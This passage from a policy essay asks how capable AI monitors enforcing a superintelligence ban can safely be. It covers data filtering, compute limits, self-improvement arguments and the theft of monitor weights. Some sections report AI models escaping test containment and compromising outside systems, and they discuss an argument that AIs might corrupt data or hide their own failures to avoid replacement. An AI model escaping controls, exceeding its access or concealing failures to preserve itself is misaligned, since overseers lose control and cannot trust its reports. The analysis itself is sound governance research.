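The AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, nevertheless took the assessment very seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is about 80% of a doubling, if the contributions multiply (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean,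 roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A monitor that good would almost certainly be above the danger level.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as one of METR's central conclusions that no bottleneck has been observed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The "if" and the "naive" are important caveats, because one year of unusually fast progress at one company is a short record to extrapolate from.

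These forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns such as a ban, so the present speed-up is more relevant to a regime than the predicted one. Making Anthropic 1.7 times as fast is very different from taking a small group of smugglers to superintelligence, because Anthropic also has expert staff and enormous data centres. The best public models are therefore probably still below the danger level in the hands of most thieves. A hostile state with its own researchers and hidden chips could get much more out of them.

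A regime that started now might be able to use current models as research monitors, but the risk would grow if it kept replacing them with the newest ones. It might also struggle to notice when its monitors had become too capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

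### Leaving the knowledge out of a monitor

A monitor's developers could try to keep it from learning how to do AI research, rather than limit its general ability. Developers choose a model's training data, so they can filter out text on a dangerous subject.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has worked fairly well for biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. The models scored much lower on tests of that subject but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, failed with less than a tenth as much text. Training one of these models took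 roughly 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the draft agreement would allow it if inspectors approved. A filtered monitor as capable as today's leading models would need an exemption.

Filtering has done less to limit hacking. Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

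The difference probably comes from how much each skill depends on specialised facts. A model that has never read about a particular virus will struggle to work out its properties. But a good programmer who has never read a hacking manual can still find mistakes in code, and Moonshot wanted its model to be a good programmer. AI research is more like hacking, since it depends on programming, mathematics and statistics. If developers removed all of those skills, the monitor couldn't read the code it was supposed to inspect.

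More precise filters might help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much training compute as unfiltered ones to reach the same level in medicine. Developers could still train the filtered models to respond to medical questions as they wished, which suggests that a model can recognise a subject it knows little about. This is encouraging for a monitor that only has to notice AI research. But medicine has its own vocabulary, and AI research is much harder to separate from ordinary programming.

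Unlike a medical chatbot, a research monitor also has to read forbidden papers and code. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so the monitor's cases would keep supplying the knowledge that the filter had removed. The regime could erase the monitor's memory after each case, but someone who stole its weights could give it as many papers as would fit in its context window.

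The thief could also retrain the stolen monitor. At 8,000 words per paper, 300 million tokens is about 28,000 papers, which is fewer than arXiv receives in a month. A large body of AI research is already public, and even if a ban stopped new publications, it couldn't remove every copy of the existing ones. Filtering would delay a thief who had to collect and prepare the material, but it wouldn't permanently keep that knowledge out of the monitor.

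Developers could therefore filter a good deal of AI research knowledge from a monitor that screens for suspicious aims or compares methods with a list, but not from one that has to judge whether an unfamiliar method would work, because that judgement requires the knowledge. A regime could send unfamiliar methods to human experts, who already have the knowledge and can't be copied. It would need enough experts to handle every case the filtered monitor didn't understand, including any that evaders had produced with AI to overwhelm the experts.

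## Where a capability ceiling for monitors could be set

A regime that can't keep dangerous knowledge out of its research monitors could still limit how capable they are. Inspectors would need to be able to check the limit, preferably before a monitor starts work, and the limit would have to stay below the danger level as technology changes. It would also have to leave monitors capable enough to do their job. People have proposed several limits, mostly for AI in general, and some suit monitors better than others.

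### Training compute

Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, so inspectors could apply a compute limit to a monitor before it is built. But two proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, suggests 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which was more than any model had used at the time.

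The lower limit would still allow many useful monitors. Gargiulo and Kulp's power detector takes almost no compute to train, and a text screener the size of the filtered biology models would take roughly 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A monitor that can judge unfamiliar research would probably need far more compute. Aguirre's limit might allow such a monitor, but it might also allow a model above the danger level.

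Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed limit. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while an equivalent model now costs $73. That is a 590-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips. Aguirre cites a study that found that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition also fell 2.5-fold a year. He concedes that if the same is true of the most capable AI, a compute limit won't be useful for very long. At that rate, a monitor trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP five years from now would be as capable as one trained with about 10<sup>29</sup> today.

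Operators can also improve a monitor after training by letting it run longer or by giving it tools, such as a search engine, a programming environment or a second model to do part of the work. None of this adds to the monitor's training compute, so the monitor could become much more capable without exceeding the regime's limit.

Aguirre closes some of these gaps. He would count all the computing behind a model's output, including the training of any larger model that supplied its training data, so developers couldn't get around the limit by distillation. He would also limit an AI system's speed to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That is generous for a monitor, since it would let a million copies of a model with 100 billion weights each read roughly 500 tokens a second. A regime could set a much lower speed limit for its own monitors, but a thief who ran a stolen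 copy on other chips could ignore that limit.

### Ability to automate AI research

Compute only roughly indicates what a monitor can do, so a regime might prefer to measure the dangerous ability itself. Leading AI companies already have thresholds for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two ways to reach its threshold:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
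- The company observes or expects AI to progress at double the earlier rate, and automated research is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more compute and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective training compute by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets two levels. AI reaches one if it has substantially accelerated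 AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

Companies use these thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards, and most are too high to serve as a ceiling for monitors. An AI that could replace every researcher at a leading company would almost certainly be above the danger level. OpenAI's "High" level is a more plausible ceiling, since it describes a good assistant to researchers rather than a replacement for them.

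The thresholds based on speed also suit monitors poorly, because they measure how fast a company is progressing, and a monitor that works for an inspectorate doesn't speed up any company's research. A successful ban would make the measure meaningless too, because when progress has nearly stopped, very little help is enough to double its pace.

Companies also find it hard to tell when they have reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about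 where the company's research is heading.

Outside reviewers suspected that Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who read METR's main report but not the confidential evidence, thought Anthropic had crossed it. If the July models had crossed it, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced it. An inspectorate's staff would probably know less about their monitor than Anthropic knows about its models.

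Inspectors could instead test the monitor directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has automated AI research and how well people can oversee it. Most of them, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time and the share of spending that goes to compute, can only be measured at a company that does AI research. The two most useful for a monitor are its scores on AI research tasks and an experiment that compares people working with the monitor, people working without it and the monitor working alone.

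The experiment matters more, because the danger level depends on what a thief could do with the monitor. A monitor that fails at research by itself might still be very useful to a skilled team. Chan and colleagues warn that such experiments are expensive because they need expert participants, and that the results depend on those participants' skill. A regime would have to guess how skilled a thief would be.

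Scores on research tasks are much easier to collect. But real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves more coordination than any test, so according to Chan and colleagues, rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Setting a ceiling requires knowing that distance. Scores also depend on the tools and instructions that testers give the model, so inspectors would have to repeat the tests whenever operators changed these. Models quickly become too capable for existing tests to measure further improvement. By early 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of every hacking test that Anthropic used.

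Another problem is choosing the score that should trigger action. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which measures like this would lead to limits. It also quotes an AI researcher who thought that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the real danger.

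Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the developers' understanding instead. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI, and would stop the work if those people couldn't. A regime could use such audits to block monitor upgrades that nobody understands. But the auditors wouldn't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, so a team could pass even if its monitor was above the danger level.

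### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from systems that are strong in three properties at once:

- **Autonomy:** it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight.
- **Generality:** it can do many tasks that nobody trained it for, and learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a wide range of tasks.

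The rules would become stricter with each additional property. Some possible monitors would fit his tiers as follows:

| Strong in | Aguirre's rule | A monitor in this tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | No special requirements | A program that compares two camera pictures |
| One | Perhaps an approved safety case before use | A detector that reads power meters |
| Two | Registration before training, then an approved safety case and independent audits | A research judge that only answers questions |
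| All three | Government approval before training, then guarantees of safety and a kill switch | An AI that investigates suspects by itself |
| Any, if over his compute limits | Banned until countries agree to raise the limits | Goertzel's guardian, probably |

A ceiling that rules out only systems with all three properties would suit monitors well, because few monitoring tasks need all three. For example, a detector can be narrow, and a system that judges research doesn't need to be able to act.

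Keeping a monitor there is difficult. Under Aguirre's definition, a system counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it so. Developers can turn a general model into an agent with a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and returns the result. A research judge would therefore probably belong in the "all three" tier, even if its makers meant it to be passive. Aguirre acknowledges that improving any one of the properties a lot tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous.

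He suggests combining several limited systems, with people able to follow what passes between them. None of the parts would be close to AGI, but the whole could be general and capable. A regime would then need to apply the ceiling to the whole system as well as to each part. Dividing the system this way would also help against theft, as long as thieves couldn't steal all the parts together.

Inspectors can measure autonomy, generality and intelligence only roughly, and only once the monitor exists. Aguirre defines these properties by example, rating GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence, and OpenAI's later model o3 as strong in intelligence. The leading models of 2026 can work for hours with little help and are probably strong in all three, so a regime that upgraded its monitors along with the industry would have crossed this line within a few years.

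Autonomy is the easiest of the three to control, because it depends partly on what the operators allow. Chan and colleagues propose, among other measures, a list of the actions an AI may take, with the level of human approval each requires. An inspector could check this list before the monitor starts work. Aguirre would go further and prove mathematically that a system has certain safety properties, for example that a person can always shut it down. People can already write such proofs for short programs, so a regime could prove that the software around a monitor lets out only a few fixed answers. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about the monitor's weights.

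### AI without goals of its own

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the AI is about each theory. To keep it from acquiring goals of its own, its makers would train it to explain observations rather than to please or imitate people.

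This suits a monitor better than most kinds of AI. An inspector mainly wants answers to questions such as "How likely is it that this data centre is training a forbidden model?" Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar job for the Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely another AI's next action is to cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high.

But the proposal limits an AI's goals, not its capabilities. If it worked, a monitor wouldn't start building better AI on its own, but someone who stole it could still use it to choose experiments for an ordinary coding model to run. Bengio and colleagues see this kind of usefulness as an advantage because they want the Scientist AI to speed up research, including research on how to build safe superintelligence. A Scientist AI could therefore be harmless by itself and still be above the danger level.

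Inspectors would also find it hard to confirm that a finished model has no goals. They could more easily check how its makers trained it, much as they would check code against an approved list. But someone with the weights could later train it to pursue goals. In 2025 the Scientist AI was only a research plan, so nobody knew how capable one could become.

### Outlawing precursors

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Authorities could therefore act before anyone has built a superintelligence, but the law's effect would depend heavily on how broadly lawmakers define a precursor.

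Leahy and Alfour, who work for the campaign group ControlAI, use the word "precursors" very broadly, to include all tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence, including AI chips and existing AI systems. A capable monitor would also be a precursor. Leahy and Alfour therefore want countries to ban superintelligence but only regulate and monitor its precursors, many of which have important scientific and military uses.

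Aguirre gives a narrower list of AI that governments should forbid as dangerous in itself. It includes AI that copies itself and evolves, can improve itself without help, was designed to escape confinement, or is deliberately deceptive. A monitor needs none of these traits to do its job. Design documents and training records might show whether its makers intended it to escape or deceive. To find out whether it can improve itself, inspectors would have to use the same imperfect tests of AI research ability.

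The human-level definition in the sponsors' summary also covers systems that are easy to modify to that level. Otherwise, a developer could remove an ability just before an inspection and restore it later. But how easy a system is to modify depends on the tools available. As those tools improve, a legal monitor could become illegal without any change to its weights. A regime would then have to replace it with a weaker one, even if evaders had become harder to catch.

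### An architecture that cannot be scaled further

Every limit so far applies to technology that could exceed it. *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, a LessWrong post, instead proposes a "tuned dead end", a kind of AI that would work well up to some level below human intelligence but that developers couldn't improve further without starting over with a different design. More computing power could help it learn more facts and separate skills, but it wouldn't get better at combining them.

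A dead-end design, one that more training wouldn't improve, is attractive because there would be no limit for anyone to remove. A thief who steals an ordinary model can continue the training from where its developers stopped.

The author wanted all general AI to use such a design, but companies would have little reason to switch unless it was also cheaper than today's methods up to the point where it stopped improving. A few months later, the author doubted this was possible, because language model training probably already uses data fairly efficiently.

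This doubt matters much less for monitors. A state doesn't need to profit from them, so it could pay for one that used ten times as much computing as a better design. For simple detection, Gargiulo and Kulp's detector is already close to a dead end, because it is a random forest and nobody expects a larger random forest to become a superintelligence.

No known AI design that stops improving with scale can read research, though. The author suggests building a chatbot from decision trees and measuring where it stops improving, but expects it to perform too poorly to reveal much. A monitor that must understand code and scientific papers currently has to use the kind of AI that has kept improving with scale.

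It is also difficult to show that a design is a dead end. Before choosing a monitor, inspectors could train versions of several sizes and see whether the results level off, but somebody might later find a change that makes them improve again. That risk is probably smaller than the steady drift of a compute limit, because finding such a change takes a new idea.

### Which monitors each ceiling would allow

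The ceilings can be compared by applying them to three possible monitors. The first is the power detector. The second is a small language model, trained with about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, that checks methods against an approved list. The third is a research judge built from a leading model of 2026.

| Ceiling | Power detector | Small text screener | Research judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
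| Training compute of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Not strong in all three of Aguirre's properties | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| No goals of its own | Allowed | Allowed if trained that way | Forbidden unless rebuilt |
| The Act's human-level definition | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
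| Dead-end architecture | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Almost any ceiling would allow the simple monitors, so a regime that needs only those could choose the ceiling that is easiest to check, a low limit on training compute. The choice is hard only if the regime needs a research judge, because the two ceilings that might allow one are also the two most likely to be above the danger level.

Anthropic's assessments illustrate how uncertain that area is. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers only months before it concluded, based on the progress it expected, that its threshold had been met.

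### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a regime finds a way to measure the relevant ability and keeps its monitor at a quarter of the danger level. If it goes on improving the monitor, the margin lasts for

time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(margin)

The recent pace of leading models on TasteVal is one doubling every three months. At that pace, a fourfold margin would last six months and a hundredfold margin only 20 months. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, the fourfold margin would last 28 months.

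Errors and delays shorten this further. If the tests can be wrong by a factor of two, the real margin may be only twofold, which would be gone in three months. Even if the tests are accurate, taking four months to notice a change, about as long as Anthropic may have taken, would cut the margin by a factor of 2.5, to 1.6.

A regime could instead freeze development by training no new monitors. The abilities stored in the weights would stop growing, but better tools and longer inference could still shrink the margin. If each doubled what the monitor could do, together they would use up the fourfold margin. The regime would also have to freeze the tools and the computing allowance, and keep the weights away from anyone who would change them.

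A monitor whose capabilities are frozen can still become dangerous, because the danger level can fall. Each discovery by a secret project leaves fewer problems for a stolen monitor to solve. If a ban slowed progress to a tenth of its recent pace, so that the danger level halved every 30 months, the fourfold margin would last five years.

Meanwhile, the floor may rise as evaders improve their disguises. Suppose the monitor is now twice as capable as it needs to be, and the floor doubles every 30 months. The frozen monitor would be too weak after two and a half years, well before it became dangerous. The regime could replace it with a better one, but not for long:

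| Months from now | Floor | Danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 |

The frozen monitor's capability is 1 on this scale. After 45 months, no monitor could be both good enough and safe. The starting values and rates are invented, but a freeze on monitors can put off that point indefinitely only if the regime also stops secret research and the spread of chips.

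### The price of caution

These calculations require measuring the distance to the danger level, which Peter Barnett argues nobody can do. In his view, nobody can tell whether an AI system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself, or predict before training what abilities a system will have. Test results are hard to translate into a level of risk, and governments may discover a threshold only after they have passed it. He therefore advises them to act early, while they can still restrain AI, rather than wait for clearer signals.

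Barnett's advice was about when to restrain AI development, but the same reasoning would put a ceiling for monitors well below the lowest plausible danger level. The ceiling would also have to account for the possibility of modification, as his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model does.

Allowing for uncertainty can lower the ceiling a great deal. Suppose a regime's best guess is that the danger level is 100 on some scale, but it could be as low as 25. If tests of a monitor can be wrong by a factor of two, the regime can accept only monitors that score below 12.5. A monitor that scores just under 12.5 might really be at little more than 6. The regime can therefore be confident that its monitors are both safe and good enough only if the floor, the least capability that monitoring requires, is no higher than about 6, or one sixteenth of its best guess at the danger level.

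Power detectors and simple screeners may well meet that condition. A research judge almost certainly doesn't, so the regime would have to send unfamiliar methods to human experts or ban them all. It would forbid more harmless research, switch off more chips whose use it couldn't confirm, and probably miss more secret work that a better monitor would recognise.

Restraining AI in general too early loses some of its benefits, but setting the ceiling for monitors too low may let through the project the ban exists to stop. Suppose a research judge would cut the chance of missing a dangerous project from 2% to 1% a year. Over 20 years, the chance of missing at least one would fall from 33% to 18%. The judge would be worth having only if it had less than about a 1% chance a year of causing the same disaster itself, through theft, misuse or its own actions. If Barnett is right, nobody can yet estimate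 that chance well enough to tell whether it is below 1%.

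## Whether the ceiling would hold

A monitor that starts below the danger level may not stay there. It could improve itself, or its operators could improve it for what seem like good reasons. A thief or an ambitious ruler could take it over. Most writing on the subject concerns self-improvement, though several people have argued that an AI would have good reasons not to build a stronger one.

### An AI with its own control problem

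In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans examines the standard story of runaway AI, in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. He models a "jungle" economy, where people don't trade and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1, and the AI starts at 0.

Suppose the AI can make itself stronger. Reaching strength y has a cost, but lets it take whatever weaker people own, so it ends up with

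(everything owned by people weaker than y) − (the cost of reaching y)

If each extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs, the AI carries on until it owns everything.

Gans then adds two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining strength takes an AI that specialises in gaining strength.

A paperclip AI deciding whether to switch on a specialist AI is in the same position as the people who made it. The specialist would have a different goal and would soon be stronger than its maker. It would then take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's, and nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

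A monitor that cared about catching forbidden projects might reason the same way, since a stronger AI might not care about catching them. AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, makes a similar argument without the economics. An AI able to create a smarter one may hold back if it can't make the smarter one share its preferences. AlexMennen thinks this problem is unlikely to stop an AI with an explicit description of its preferences, presumably because it could copy the description into its successor. It might stop an AI without such a description, which people and most AI today also lack. Goertzel's guardian has an explicit list of goals, so it would have less of this natural caution and depend more on its designed inhibition.

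### Where the argument breaks

Gans discusses two ways his result could fail. First, the AI might be able to specify the specialist's goal so exactly that the specialist would hand over the resources and stop. He doubts this, because the specialist could never be sure its work was finished and might keep gathering strength in case it was needed again. Second, an AI might be able to improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, in which case it would take everything after all. Gans says he can't settle in the paper whether such an AI is possible.

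A more important problem for a ban is that the paperclip AI in Gans's model would switch on a research specialist, because research doesn't directly give anyone the strength to take other people's resources. But a suppression regime exists to stop AI research, so a monitor that followed the model exactly could still break the ban.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. He argues that even an AI that retrains itself risks ending up with different goals. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to care about bending metal. If it trains a better version with the same reward, the new version may discover that casting is faster and come to care about that instead. The new version would make more paperclips, but the original AI would regard it as a failure. Salib cites a real AI that learned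 to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib thinks recognising this danger is easier for an AI than improving itself, and that solving alignment is harder than either. If AIs gain these abilities in that order, an AI will understand the risk before it can improve itself, and will wait to do so until it has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

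The leading companies already use AI to help develop its successors, and it does this work because people ask it to. Salib's argument doesn't cover AI tools with no awareness of their own goals, and he warned that people might push AI past human level themselves. Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues for refusal because the successors may be misaligned. A regime could train its monitor to refuse this work, but somebody could later retrain it to comply.

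Another reply applies to AIs that do act on their own goals. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each AI would only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, and might find another AI's mind easier to interpret than people do. That makes each step look safer, but the risk accumulates. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the original goals, they have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 steps. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts, as Omohundro did, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

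The monitor's caution about building a successor would depend partly on its own success rate, and would be weakest when it is failing. Suppose a successor with the right goals would catch 99% of forbidden projects, and one with the wrong goals would catch none. A monitor that already catches 90% should build the successor only if it is at least 91% sure of getting the goals right (0.90 ÷ 0.99). If evaders have reduced its success rate to 30%, it needs to be only about 30% sure.

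A monitor might become more capable even if it never builds a successor. In the comments on AlexMennen's post, Turchin agreed that an AI might avoid creating a new version of itself, but thought it could still become mildly superhuman by slowly accumulating hardware, training and knowledge. A monitor that helps run a regime's data centres would have more opportunity to do this than most AIs.

### One round of the upgrade race

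The operators don't share the monitor's reasons for caution, and they will be under pressure to improve it whenever evaders get better at hiding. The following example uses invented numbers to show what one round of improvement could do, with the original monitor's capability set at 1.

| Event | Monitor | Floor | Danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Evaders find better disguises | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
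| The regime upgrades its monitor | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Some of the new methods leak | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |

The leak raises the floor because evaders use the methods to improve their disguises, and it lowers the danger level because a thief would have fewer problems left to solve.

After one round, the monitor is twice as capable but only just good enough. The danger level was four times the monitor's capability and is now 1.6 times. If evaders double the floor again, the floor will reach 4, and no monitor will be both good enough and safe. Preventing the leak would help only a little. The second round would then leave a window between 3.2 and 4, which is too narrow to use if tests can be wrong by a factor of two.

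The regime might also be slow to notice that it needed an upgrade. Suppose 100 secret projects start each year, the monitor catches 95, and one in ten of those it misses eventually comes to light. Officials would hear of a missed project about once every two years. If better disguises cut the number caught to 80, they would hear of about two a year. But even at the old rate, there is a 9% chance of hearing of two or more in a given year, so after one such year they couldn't be sure that the monitor was catching fewer projects.

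They also couldn't rely on the monitor to tell them. Salib argues that AIs have a reason to obstruct research on better models, because people tend to stop running obsolete ones. He suggests AIs could corrupt researchers' data or produce misleading results. A monitor with this motive would be very good at enforcing the ban, but might also hide its own failures to avoid being replaced.

Officials could answer some new disguises without a more capable AI, by adding sensors, removing chips from circulation or writing a new rule, as Gargiulo and Kulp did for their power detector. These measures catch more evaders without bringing the monitor closer to the danger level. The race between evaders and monitors is most dangerous when the monitors judge research, because no simple rule can replace their judgement. Turchin's dilemma about needing ever more advanced AI also applies to these monitors.

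Whether there is a second round depends mostly on the evaders' AI. If the ban stops nearly all research, evaders will have little more than the models that existed when it began, and may run out of new ways to hide their work. But officials may still push for upgrades, because a missed project would cause a scandal and nobody would see the danger of a more capable monitor until something went wrong.

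### The laboratory that may break the ban

Upgrading the monitor would bring back the start-up problem, because a laboratory would have to do work the regime forbids to everyone else. Even retraining an existing model to judge research might require an exemption from the draft agreement's limit on further training, and replacing it with a better model almost certainly would.

The laboratory would also have to do other forbidden work. Some of its staff would have to invent ways to beat the regime, because testing whether a new monitor can detect disguised activity requires disguises at least as good as the evaders'. If the staff's notes leaked, evaders could use them.

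Large projects are hard to keep secret, including the regime's own. If the laboratory has 300 staff and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak is 26% in a year and 95% in ten years. Closing the laboratory between upgrades would reduce the number of people with access, but it would also leave some of the world's most skilled AI researchers looking for other work.

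The United States and China would each worry that the other might take over the laboratory and use it to build a superintelligence. An upgrade would make such a takeover more dangerous. At the pace TasteVal recently measured, one doubling every three months, a state that seized the first monitor in the table could reach the danger level in six months. After the upgrade and leak, it would need only about two months. A joint laboratory would let each country watch the other, though scientists from both would learn everything the laboratory discovered.

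### Containment at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests how hard it might be to contain such a laboratory's models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during tests of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

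On September 20, a different failure gave a research model limited internet access, which it used to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

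In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. According to 日本時事新聞, it monitors everything these models produce, and a central control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Previously, stopping a job depended on whether researchers had built a way to do so into its program. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the expanded monitoring requires about 20% more computing, which a state could easily afford.

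Neither incident involved a model making itself more capable, so they provide little evidence about self-improvement. They do show that a wealthy company with a strong interest in containing its models failed to do so twice in three months, although in September it noticed quickly and the model seems to have done little harm.

A monitor at work may be harder to isolate than a model in training. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When its staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and depends more on alignment and monitoring from then on. A research judge that reads one case at a time could stay isolated, but an AI that searches the world's sales records and camera feeds would be much more like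 the model OpenAI's staff use for ordinary work.

The regime could at least require a written safety argument before each upgrade. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. They are harder to write for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers didn't expect.

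### Stealing the monitor

How quickly operators can stop a leak matters because stolen weights can't be recalled. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief with two and a half hours could take the whole model. In 15 minutes the thief would get about 11% of it, and in 35 seconds less than half a per cent.

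A monitor would be easier to protect from theft over a network than a commercial model, which sends long answers to millions of users. A research judge mostly needs to send out short verdicts, so its operators could limit all outgoing data to one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights through that connection would take 1,000 days. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so physical security and the number of sites become more important. If 50 national inspectorates each had a copy, and each had a 0.1% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% a year. Keeping the monitor at one site would reduce that risk, but every country would have to send its evidence there, and a single attack could stop monitoring everywhere.

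Joint control could make theft by a government harder. The states could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that, for example, at least three of five governments must cooperate to use it. If each government had an independent 5% chance a year of trying to misuse the monitor, the chance that at least three would do so in the same year would be about 0.1%. Real governments aren't independent, since allies may act together or one may pressure the others. The weights also have to be decrypted while the monitor is running, so the host country might copy them without the other governments' parts of the key.

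The same rule makes paralysis more likely, because three unwilling governments could keep the monitor switched off while a secret project went ahead. Letting any two governments run it would prevent that, but those two could also abuse it.

### Rulers who want it for something else

A ceiling on monitors' capability does not stop a government from misusing them to find opposition groups. Software that finds hidden laboratories through purchases, travel and contacts can find these groups in the same way, without being made more capable.

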